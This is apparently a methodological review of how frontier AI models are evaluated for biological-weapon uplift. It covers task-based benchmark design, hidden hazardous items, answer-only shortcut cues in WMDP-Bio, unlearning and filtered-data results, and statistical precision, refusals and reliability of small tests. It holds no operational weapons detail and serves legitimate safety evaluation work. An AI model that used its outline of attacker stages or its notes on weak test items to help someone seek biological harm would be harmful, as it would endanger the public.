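The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, which biosecurity researchers described in three papers in December 2025, starts with the attacker's tasks and derives the questions from them. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier tests for using scattered questions, ignoring differences between attackers, and leaving out steps that aren't strictly biological, such as choosing a target. To illustrate the problem with scattered questions,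 they imagine a model that fails 75 percent of the questions on practical know-how, but whose correct answers together explain how to complete one dangerous task. The total score would make this model look much safer than it is.

The questions depend on the type of attacker. A state programme might ask about the latest techniques, while a small extremist group would ask how to obtain any usable agent. The team stresses low-skilled attackers because it believes they are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. But these attackers' questions are hard to use in a test because an innocent beginner might ask the same things.

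Ten biosecurity experts helped the team define nine categories of activity and then identified 117 tasks within them. They marked each task as essential or merely helpful, and as technical, operational or both. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology then wrote questions that an attacker might ask. The team started with 2,991 questions and kept 1,361. About 30 percent of these concern planning, 20 percent acquisition, 28 percent production and 15 percent delivery, which are the four general steps. The other 7 percent concern avoiding detection, which matters at every step.

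*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned this structure into a test. They collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts by writing new ones, playing the part of attackers and searching existing benchmarks. After they removed duplicates and prompts that would not reveal uplift, meaning an advantage over ordinary search tools, 1,010 remained.

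This selection leaves out some of the help a model could give an attacker. The team set aside questions about terrorism in general, which makes the test more specific to biology, but a real attacker might need that help too. It also dropped questions that a web search can answer, though Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that a model provides uplift if it finds and combines public information much faster than a person could.

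*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the finished test in which 15 experts rated 942 answers from an unnamed open-source model. On scales from 0 to 10, the answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy but only 4.8 for completeness. The team saw no drastic differences between the nine categories. However, although the test has 1,010 prompts, the percentages for the smallest category imply that it contained only about 18 answers, so one answer could shift its result by more than five points. So far, the framework covers only bacteria and doesn't account for AI agents or automated laboratories.

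### Coverage and secrecy

The team published its nine categories but restricted the list of 117 tasks to vetted users, because the list could be used to plan an attack. Li and colleagues removed their most sensitive questions, and Liu and colleagues withheld the prompt for the DNA-screening task. Each decision is sensible, but together they mean that outsiders can inspect the harmless items and must take the items closest to the threat on trust. If a company reports a low score on secret questions about delivery, readers can't tell whether the questions were relevant or how many there were.

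Companies also leave out details that would not help an attacker. In one Anthropic trial, people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25 percent. Anthropic set its threshold for significant added risk at five times this baseline. Ho and Berg point out that this would be 125 percent, and Anthropic did not explain whether scores could exceed 100. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no thresholds for individual tests.

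Benign stand-ins are one partial remedy. The designer replaces a dangerous organism or procedure with a harmless one that should require the same skill. Outsiders can then read the question, and models are less likely to refuse it. Refusals are a serious problem in this field. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions in two of its biology tests.

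Some evidence suggests that stand-ins work. Li and colleagues kept private 122 biology questions that they had removed from WMDP as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. But two models is a very small sample, and the private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones, so the result is weak evidence about other formats or practical tasks. Ackerman and colleagues object to stand-ins because the public literature on known weapons agents differs from the literature on ordinary microbes. It generally covers laboratory work less and the agents' history as weapons more, so a model's ability could be higher or lower than the stand-in suggests. Evaluators with access to hazardous material could measure the effect by writing pairs of questions that differ only in the organism, then publish the difference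 in scores without the questions.

Reviewers cleared to read the hazardous items can check coverage directly. They should place the items in the table before seeing the designers' labels, which they may otherwise accept without checking. It also matters who employs the reviewers. Ho and Berg note that companies arguably have an incentive to under-report dangerous abilities, and suggest that evaluations by outside bodies may deserve more trust. The public still has to rely on the reviewers' judgment of the questions' quality.

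A developer can also publish the coverage table without the items. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes sample wording in which a developer describes the threat a test addresses and the attacker, a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate degree in science. The developer in the sample also discloses that the questions do not specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons. Adding the number of items in each cell would take one more line per step and reveal very little, provided the rows stay as general as "acquisition" or "production".

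Readers can spot an empty row from published counts, but they can't tell whether the 30 questions in a full row are any good, and a developer could fill the table by labelling questions generously. The table is therefore most convincing if cleared reviewers fill it in themselves and publish their counts, how well they agreed with each other and any row they consider weak. Stand-in questions can then show everyone else roughly what the real ones are like.

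### Manual skill and the choice of scenario

The hands-on column would be empty for almost any test with written answers, because a model's perfect description of a delicate procedure doesn't show whether a beginner could carry it out. Ho and Berg distinguish this physical skill, which people learn by doing, from other tacit knowledge that written questions can test. They suspect that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on skill, because virologists don't seem to rank it well above other obstacles, but they think settling the question will probably take physical trials. Getting access to a well-equipped laboratory is another obstacle that written questions can hardly represent. An evaluator should keep the empty column in the table so that nobody mistakes a full set of written questions for full coverage.

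A table can also be complete for the wrong scenario. Li and colleagues had mainly transmissible agents in mind, whereas the Biothreat framework deals with bacteria and includes attackers with little skill, so the same questions could cover one scenario well and leave large gaps in the other. To check how much this matters, evaluators can have a different group write a second scenario and then sort the items again. If 88 of 100 items fit a step in the first scenario but only 50 fit one in the second, any claim based on the test should name the scenario it assumes.

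Both groups could still be wrong, and any route that neither has thought of will be missing from both tables. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody on their team or among their experts has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases. They warn that attackers may be more motivated than test designers to find unusual routes.

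## Finding questions that can be answered without reading them

A question can sit in the right cell of a coverage table and still test very little, because a model may be able to pick the correct option without reading the question. Here is an invented item about baking:

*A loaf has a dense, gummy layer just above its bottom crust. What is the most likely cause?*

- Stale flour
- Too much salt
- The baker took the loaf out of the oven before the starch in its centre had set
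- A cold kitchen

Someone who sees only the four answer options can find the right one in two ways. They can pick the third option because it is by far the longest and most detailed. They can also notice that all four options are things that spoil bread, guess that the question describes an underbaked loaf, and answer from knowledge of baking. An item is a shortcut item if the first way works, because cues in the options or format are then enough to answer it without the knowledge it should test. The usual check for shortcut items can't distinguish the two ways, so its results need interpretation.

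### Running a choices-only test

The evaluator shows a model the options without the question and asks it to choose the correct one using any strategy. The share of questions it gets right is its choices-only accuracy. If the options contain no clues to the answer, this should be close to chance, which is 25 percent for four options. If the correct answers are unevenly spread over the letters, the right comparison is the share of questions whose correct answer is the most common letter, since a model could score that much by always choosing that letter.

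Some models don't give a valid answer when the question is removed. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) left chat models out of its tests because they may learn to reject a prompt that contains no question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gave every invalid answer a score of 0.25, as if the model had guessed. Counting these answers as wrong would make the options seem to reveal less about the correct answer than they do.

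The next step is to flag individual items, which requires more than one model because a single model can be right by luck. On a test of 1,273 four-option items, a model that guessed blindly would be right on about 318. Two such models would both be right on about 80 items, three on about 20 and four on about 5. Requiring more models to agree removes lucky guesses, but it also misses items whose cues only some models pick up. Finally, the evaluator scores the models' ordinary answers, given with the question visible, separately on the flagged items and on the rest.

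### The audit of WMDP-Bio

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP. Given only the answer options, Llama 3.3 70B got 54.67 percent right, Llama 4 Scout 51.38 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.12 percent. All three models got the same 405 questions right (31.81 percent of the test). The researchers removed those and named the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust.

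If all three models had guessed blindly, they would all have been right on only about 20 questions. If each had its observed accuracy but their successes were unrelated, the expected number would be 1,273 × 0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012, or about 179. At the other extreme, if one block of questions was easy for every model and all three guessed on the rest, the block would have to make up about 36 percent of the test to produce the average accuracy of 52 percent, and all three would be right on about 470 questions. The observed number, 405, is much closer to 470 than to 179, so the models mostly succeed on the same questions and must share cues or knowledge.

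The three models could also have memorized the test, which is public. Cao and colleagues consider memorization the main cause of choices-only success in general. After they trained Llama-2-7B on questions from 15 subjects of MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, its choices-only accuracy rose from 30.8 to 63.1 percent on those subjects, but only from 27.7 to 36.5 percent on 15 others. Memorization is a poor explanation for WMDP-Bio, however, because Llama 3.3 had the highest choices-only accuracy of the three even though its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

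On the 868 remaining questions, the three models' choices-only accuracies work out to about 34, 29 and 27 percent. These figures are close to chance, but they make the benchmark look better than it is, because the same models were used to choose which questions to drop. Testing a fourth model that was not used in the selection would give a fairer estimate.

Prompting a model is also a fairly weak way to look for cues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model to pick out correct answers from the options alone, then tested it on new items. One of their tests was GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the commonsense test HellaSwag. Models prompted with only the options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model did better, scoring 93 percent compared with 87 percent. WMDP-Bio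 Robust could also contain cues that prompting misses.

Developers still report scores on the full set. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives results for four models, ranging from 78.1 to 86.4 percent. Even if the top scorer, Llama 4 Maverick, got all 405 flagged questions right, it must have answered about 695 of the other 868 correctly, or 80 percent, so the flagged questions added at most about six points to its score. They matter more for weaker models. One model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 52.79 percent on the full set but 43.20 percent on the 868 unflagged questions.

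### Whether the flagged questions still need biology

Results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest that at least some of the 405 flagged questions do require biology. They trained several models of the same design, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. Comparing the two groups shows which questions depend on that text.

| Training data | Accuracy on the 405 flagged questions | Accuracy on the other 868 |
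|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 49.14% | 34.68% |

The weak filter lowered accuracy by 16.5 points on the flagged questions and by 9.3 points on the rest. If test-taking tricks were enough to answer the flagged questions, removing biology text should have made little difference to accuracy on them, so many evidently still require biology knowledge. The gap between the two drops isn't strong enough evidence that the flagged questions depend on biology more than the others do. It is about 7 points, with a standard error of about 4 points if the answers are treated as independent.

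The same table also shows that cues help. After weak filtering, the model was almost 32 points above chance on the flagged questions but only 9 on the others. Some of that may come from biology that the filter missed, or from general knowledge. But the flagged questions were also much easier for the unfiltered model, and the longest option alone is a strong clue, as discussed below.

Filtering may also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check whether this explained the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models, the researchers trained one of each on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions. Each gained only about two points on WMDP-Bio Robust, and the gap remained.

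A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that part of the 16.5-point drop could reflect lost familiarity with the vocabulary rather than lost facts. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology, and the models' scores on the biology questions often went up. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit cues in the questions.

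### Guessing the hidden question

Knowledge can help a model answer without seeing the question because the options often reveal what the question was. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues tested four open models on three general benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the model scored higher when shown only the options than it would have by always giving the most common answer letter. They then had one model, Llama 2, infer a question from each set of options and answer it. They examined 43 cases in which the inferred question made sense and the model chose the correct option. In 42 percent of them, the inferred question meant the same as the original. None of these questions matched the original word for word, so the model was probably not just reciting a memorized test.

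Newer models are better at this. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options and read the reasoning that some of them wrote before answering. When a model tried to infer the question and then chose correctly, its version matched the original 83 percent of the time on a school science test and 77 percent on MMLU. When it chose wrongly, the figures were 9 and 13 percent. The models also recalled facts about the options and ruled out false ones. Some relied on superficial cues, such as picking a number because it looked "messy", but this was more typical of wrong answers than right ones. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so the researchers treat it as soft evidence, though it passed three standard checks.

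One of their examples uses such reasoning to repair an item. The question asks which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only object that doesn't belong in a kitchen, and this was the correct answer. The researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, and the model then chose wrongly.

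In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) turned the distinction into an automatic check. Three models try to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. If they choose correctly, another model compares the guessed question with the real one, and the tool flags the item only if the two differ. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this comparison reduced the share of suspect items from 83 to 6 percent. The best judging model agreed with human annotators on 82 percent of items, while a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 64 percent. The check is therefore useful for auditing a whole benchmark, but a person should still read an item before deleting it.

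The researchers audited twelve general benchmarks but no hazard benchmarks. The 405 flagged WMDP questions would be a good place to start, and results from the filtered models suggest the tool would clear a fair number of them.

Whether a cleared item is valid depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. WMDP is meant to measure knowledge, and a model that reconstructs a question and answers it correctly has shown some knowledge. Virology troubleshooting, as defined earlier, begins with an account of a failed experiment. A model that works out the answer from the options hasn't used that account, so it may know which faults are common without being able to tell which one occurred. BenchMarker would pass such an item, but an evaluator who wants to measure troubleshooting should reject it.

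The audit also found that removing shortcut items did not change the ranking of ten models. This is reassuring when a benchmark is used to choose the best model, but less so for hazard tests, where a developer usually compares one model's score with a threshold and a few extra points can move the score across it.

### Cues from length, detail and position

Length is the most obvious cue in WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) puts the figure at 42 percent and reports that options such as "All of the above" are correct most of the time. The paper also tested a small model, gemma-2b-it, with the four options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 172 questions correctly in every order, and 39 of these even with the question removed. Such consistency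 is nearly impossible by luck and can't come from the position of the answer, so the model must have relied on the wording of the options.

The evidence for WMDP's cybersecurity questions is much thinner. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) removed hazardous facts from a model and then tried to restore them by training it on different facts from the same field. Accuracy rose on 21 questions, and the longest option was correct in 11 of them (52 percent). It was correct in only 1 of the other 7 (14 percent), so one more question would have doubled that percentage.

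Sondej and Yang also asked a Claude model to look for patterns in the questions on which accuracy had risen. It suggested that the correct answers tended to be the most specific options and to describe what software does. This is plausible, because a question writer has to make the correct answer precise enough to be defensible and may take less care over the others. But it is a guess based on 28 questions. An evaluator could test it by running a choices-only test on all the cyber questions and having people rate how specific each option is.

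Models can also use the position and labels of the options to find the correct answer. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made 1,000 questions and their options out of random words, then picked the "correct" option at random. The questions have no real answers, so accuracy should be 25 percent. The models first saw five worked examples. When the correct answers in the examples were in the same position as in the test question, the models picked up the pattern. Some scored above 95 percent, and none of the 13 averaged below 40 percent.

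A choices-only test would not reliably catch this fault. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the options in their choices-only tests, average accuracy on a school science benchmark fell only from 38.37 to 38.19 percent, so position explains little of models' success without the question. An evaluator has to check for position effects separately, by moving the correct answer while keeping the question visible.

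Nowak and colleagues propose replacing the letters that label the options with dashes and having the model write out its chosen option in full. A small language model then matches this answer to the most similar option. On ordinary benchmarks, this cut the variation in accuracy between option orderings to about a third and hardly changed average accuracy. A hazard evaluator who keeps the letters can still leave out worked examples, or vary the position of the correct answers in them, and average the score over several orderings.

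### What each remedy does to the construct

An evaluator who finds shortcuts can remove the affected items or change the format, but changing the format usually also changes the ability the test measures.

| Remedy | What the model has to do | Success by blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Delete flagged items | Recognize the right answer among four | 25% |
| Score each option without listing it | Find the right answer the most probable continuation | 25% |
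| Free answer matched to a reference | Produce the right answer | Close to zero |
| Mark every true statement | Judge all the statements correctly | 1 in 2ᵏ for k statements |
| Pool the options of several questions | Recognize the right answer among many plausible ones | 5% for a pool of 20 |

Deleting the flagged questions leaves the task unchanged but may change the mix of topics. If most of them concern one step of the threat, deleting them opens a gap in coverage, so the evaluator should recount the coverage table. Deletion also discards the flagged questions that do need biology. Rewriting the answer options avoids both losses but can introduce new faults. For example, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by a language model. According to the BenchMarker audit, the share of items with more than one correct answer rose from 10 percent in MMLU to 22 percent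 in MMLU-Pro. In one item, the correct answer is "zero", but the added option "does not change" is also correct.

The cloze format scores each answer option separately, so the model can't compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues ran each question four times, once with each option as the answer. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each option's words, corrected for length, and took the most probable option as the model's choice. They could not convert 197 of the 1,273 questions, because those questions make sense only when all the options are listed.

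The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, which outsiders often don't have, and it doesn't let the model reason before answering. Chandak and colleagues used mathematics problems to measure how well several formats agreed with whether the model could produce the right answer unaided. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26 and cloze only 0.07. This makes one of O'Brien and colleagues' results hard to interpret. Their filtered models scored at chance on the cloze questions but above chance on WMDP-Bio Robust. Cues may explain the multiple-choice result, or the cloze format may have missed knowledge that the models still had.

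Chandak and colleagues recommend hiding the options, letting the model write an answer, and having a second model decide whether it matches a reference answer. On the mathematics problems, agreement was 0.97 even when a very small model did the matching. On two science and general-knowledge tests, the better matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The method cost no more than multiple choice, partly because models write longer responses when they are given options.

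Of these formats, free answers come closest to measuring troubleshooting ability, but many multiple-choice questions don't make clear what kind of answer is wanted once the options are removed. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions, and the remainder leaned towards science and engineering. A failed experiment may also have several reasonable explanations, so virologists would need to write a list of acceptable answers. The matching model could wrongly accept a vague answer or one that names several causes, which Chandak and colleagues did not test. The model being tested may also refuse more often if it has to write out a sensitive detail instead of choosing a letter.

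The VCT asks test-takers to mark every true statement. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if its answer matches the key exactly. There are 2ᵏ ways to mark k statements true or false, so a blind guess succeeds 1 time in 16 with four statements and 1 time in 1,024 with ten. Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on the VCT, which is far above chance in this format but would be below chance on a four-option multiple-choice test.

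The format measures thoroughness as well as knowledge, because a model gets credit for a question only if it judges every statement correctly. A model that judges each statement correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, gets 66 percent of the four-statement questions right but only 35 percent of the ten-statement ones. A reader could mistake this difference for a gap in knowledge. Requiring complete correctness may be reasonable for advice to a beginner, because one wrong instruction can ruin an experiment. But a model would get no credit for being right about the decisive fault and wrong about a minor one, even though it could still be a great help.

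Wording can give away answers in this format too. If a model could judge 70 percent of statements correctly from their wording alone, it would get about 24 percent of four-statement questions right without seeing the question text, compared with about 6 percent by blind guessing. The choices-only test is therefore still necessary, and the baseline for a question with k statements is 1 in 2ᵏ.

**Pooling options.** In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pool the options from several questions on the same passage or topic into one list and have the model assign an answer to each question. A model that relied on eliminating three weak options will lose points, while one that recognizes the right answer should not, provided no option from another question also fits. On a reading test, the strongest model lost 3 points and the weakest 24. Elimination seems to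 inflate the scores of weaker models much more, though a model that rules out false options may be using real partial knowledge. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that near-perfect scores with few options often fall when there are a hundred.

Changing a test's format also invalidates its old thresholds. Chandak and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by more than 20 points when the same models had to write their answers instead of choosing from options. A model that exceeded a developer's threshold in multiple choice could fall below it in the new format even though its abilities hadn't changed. Shortcuts mostly cause false alarms, but keeping an old threshold with a harder format can hide a dangerous ability. Before switching formats, a developer should run both on the same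 models and set a new threshold.

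## Measuring precision in small and secret test sets

A developer who compares a hazard score with a threshold needs to know how far off the score could be. Hazard benchmarks are often small, because experts have to write and check every item, so the error can be large. It comes from three sources:

- The choice of items. Another set of equally good questions would have produced a somewhat different score.
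- Variation between runs. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.
- The test conditions, such as the prompt, the tools, the time limit and the treatment of refusals.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from repeated runs. If one model always gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets 52, repeating the test would confirm the gap every time. But a different 100 questions could easily have moved either score by 5, so the gap is little evidence that the higher-scoring model knows more. Neither part includes the effect of the test conditions, which an evaluator can measure only by changing the conditions and running the test again.

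### Intervals for small tests

If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the binomial standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The version of the VCT in the *Beam Model Technical Report* has 107 text-only items. A model that gets 48 of them right scores 45 percent, with a standard error of 4.8 points and a margin of about 9 points either way. The model is clearly better than the virologists, who scored 21.1 percent on these items, but its true accuracy could be above or below a 50 percent threshold.

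The formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 0 or 100 percent. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, p and the standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies that the model never succeeds. The exact method finds the highest success rate compatible with 20 failures. A model that succeeds 16.8 percent of the time would fail 20 tasks in a row with a probability of 0.832²⁰, or about 2.5 percent, so the exact 95 percent upper limit is 16.8 percent.

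In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, none of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice machines, even with ten attempts at each. For a model that succeeds on 0 of 10 machines, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate extends up to 31 percent. Getting that upper limit below 5 percent would take 72 machines without a success, which is one reason small tests are better at revealing a dangerous ability than at ruling one out.

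Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often different intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, simulated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and repeated this five times. At 100 questions, the normal 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly redrawing questions from the test's own results, were also too narrow. The exact interval was wider than necessary.

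Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a correction that most statistics software includes, or a Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand. For 0 out of 20, both give an upper limit of 16.1 percent. For 48 out of 107, the Wilson interval runs from 35.8 to 54.3 percent, almost the same as the normal interval, so the choice of method matters mainly when accuracy is close to 0 or 100 percent. The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval because it drew the true accuracies from the even distribution that the method assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian interval generally still did at least as well as the normal interval.

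### What ± 0.3 can mean

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all 322 questions of the original VCT and reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3%, averaged over at least ten runs. The binomial standard error for 322 questions is 2.8 points, about nine times as large. SecureBio doesn't define the ±, but it is so small that it probably covers only the variation between runs.

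Another SecureBio test, World Class Biology, has 96 questions. SecureBio gives ± 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 3.8 points for four models with similar scores on it. All four answered the same questions, so the error from the choice of questions should be about the same for each, at up to 5 points. Because the reported figures vary so much, they probably depend on how many times SecureBio ran each model and how consistent the model's answers were.

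The size of the VCT figure also fits this reading. If 0.3 points is the standard error of an average over ten runs, the average variance within a question is 0.003² × 322 × 10, or about 0.029. A model would have that variance if it were equally likely to be right or wrong on about 12 percent of the questions and gave the same result every time on the rest, which is plausible. Including the error from the choice of questions raises the standard error to about 2.6 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 47 to 57 percent.

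Meta's intervals include both sources of error, because its bootstrap redraws the questions and then the runs for each question. On the 101 text-only items in the VCT's earlier version, Meta's margins for its four models range from 6.2 to 8.3 points. These margins are more than twenty times as wide as SecureBio's, partly because SecureBio used three times as many questions, but mostly because the two reports' figures include different sources of error.

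Variation between runs is enough to measure precision only if the questions are everything the evaluator cares about. A complete list of the tasks an attacker must accomplish could meet that condition, but 322 virology questions are a sample from a much larger subject.

Running each question more times makes the score more precise, but only up to a point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with a single run, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to make the runs agree. In his true-or-false example, a temperature of zero removes the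 variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, because the model always gets right the questions it would usually get right and always fails the others.

### Comparing models on the same items

Comparing two models item by item is more precise than comparing only their total scores. Suppose model A gets 48 of the 107 VCT items right and model B gets 58, a difference of 9.3 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 6.8 points and an interval from −4.0 to 22.7, so the models could be equally good.

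Now suppose the evaluator compares the models item by item and finds that both were right on 43 and both wrong on 44. Only B was right on 15, and only A on 5. The 87 items on which they agree give no evidence of which is better, and the standard error of the difference falls to 4.1 points. The interval now runs from 1.3 to 17.3 points, which favours B. With so few disagreements, the result still depends on a handful of items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the paired comparison for small tests.

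Wang calculates the gain for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, two models that score around 50 percent need to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging may help less on hazard tests. If the reading of SecureBio's figure above is right, GPT-5.5's answers to the VCT vary little between runs, so there is little variation to average away.

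Many published rankings depend on gaps too small for any of these methods to detect. Reflection reports that its model Beam came first of 13 on the 100-question Human Pathogens Capabilities Test with 61 percent. The next four models scored between 60 and 60.7 percent, so the top five were within one question of each other. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, carries a warning that the same model's score can vary by more than such a gap between two runs.

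Comparing many models also produces false differences. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about four pairs would differ significantly at the 5 percent level. Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* and concluded that claims about their ranking need pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

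### Related items

Six questions about one experiment give less information than six questions about different experiments, because a model that misunderstands the experiment may get all six wrong. If items come in sets of m and the results within a set have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Miller gives a more general formula for sets of different sizes. Applying it to DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

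World Class Biology has 96 questions in 46 sets. Beam scored 37.9 percent on it, with a standard error of about 5 points if the questions are unrelated and about 7 if Beam gets the questions in each set either all right or all wrong. Meta wrote the 400 questions in one of its own tests from 60 laboratory protocols. It reports margins of just under 5 points, almost exactly what the binomial formula gives for 400 unrelated questions. A correlation of only 0.1 between questions from the same protocol would make those margins about a quarter wider.

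Repeated answers to the same question are also related. Reflection ran each model three times and pooled the results, which gives 321 answers on the VCT's text-only items. Treating these as 321 separate questions would give a standard error of 2.8 points for Beam's score of 52 percent, but the true figure could be as high as 4.8. Underestimates like this seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

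### Prompts, failed attempts and refusals

Meta tested its own model with six system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a question), and the VCT scores ranged from 20.2 to 24.0 percent. Some of that range is chance, because if each score is based on about 700 answers, as in Meta's main VCT test, six equally good prompts could easily differ by two or three points. But on each of the four tests Meta tried, the best result came from using either no prompt or a one-sentence prompt, so part of the difference is probably real.

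Choosing the best of several prompts is sensible in a hazard test, since an attacker can also try several. But it slightly inflates the score, because the best prompt's result was probably due partly to chance. An evaluator can avoid this by using some items to choose the prompt and reporting the score on the rest.

The amount of reasoning a model does before answering can matter even more. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ran models at different reasoning settings on 820 general reasoning problems. In several model families, the difference in score between the lowest and highest settings was at least as large as the gap between neighbouring families. A hazard score is therefore hard to interpret without the reasoning setting.

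Evaluators also have to decide what to do with attempts that produce no usable answer. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 failed to complete 2.3 percent of its attempts at GIM. It scored lower than at the next setting down when these attempts were counted as wrong, but higher when they were treated as missing data. Leaving failures out makes sense when the cause is technical, but a model may also run out of time because it can't do the task. On one part of ABC-Bench, Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82 percent. Reflection excluded two more attempts that ran out of time after the model repeatedly misused a tool. Counting them as failures lowers the score to 77 percent.

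Refusals can affect a score more than all of this. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, counting refusals as wrong gives a score of (1 − r)a. If the model could have answered every refused question correctly, its true score would be (1 − r)a + r. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.4 refused about 16 percent of World Class Biology and scored 57.2 percent on the rest, so its score could be anywhere from 48 to 64 percent. GPT-5.5's score of 53.2 percent falls within that range, so which model ranks higher depends on how refusals are counted. More questions or more runs would not narrow the range.

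Leaving out refused questions can bias the score, because models are likely to refuse the questions closest to the threat, which may be harder or easier than the rest. Reflection counted refusals as wrong on the VCT and did not record them separately, so readers can't calculate the range of possible scores from its results. Refusals can also contain answers. On one ABC-Bench task, GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23 percent of attempts but usually still submitted something partly correct.

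The best remedy is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training. OpenAI turned off its biological content filter for the GPT-5.5 tests, and the model then refused none of the VCT questions. If no such version is available, the evaluator should report both ends of the range.

### Reliability depends on the models tested

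Reliability is the share of score differences between models that reflects real differences, so it describes a group of models rather than a single one. A simple way to estimate it is to divide the items at random into two halves, score every model on both, and correlate the results. Items about the same experiment should go into the same half. If they are split, a misunderstanding that affects all of them looks like agreement between the halves.

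If the two halves of the 100-question virology test in the earlier example correlate at 0.78 across the 30 models, that is the reliability of a 50-question test. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts it to 0.88 for the full test. With only 30 models, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.74 to 0.94.

The result also depends on how the items happened to be divided. Kuder and Richardson's formula 20, or KR-20, avoids this by using all the items at once:

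KR-20 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/σ²)

Here k is the number of items, pᵢ is the share of models that get item i right, and σ² is the variance of the models' total scores. If the items were uncorrelated, σ² would equal the sum of the item variances and KR-20 would be zero. The more the same models succeed on different items, the larger σ² becomes. Suppose a test has 100 items, the item variances add up to 20, and the total scores have a standard deviation of 14. KR-20 is then 100/99 × (1 − 20/196), or 0.91. Coefficient alpha generalizes KR-20 to items with partial credit and to results averaged over several runs.

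Running the whole test twice and correlating the scores would give a much higher figure, but a misleading one, because the questions are the same both times.

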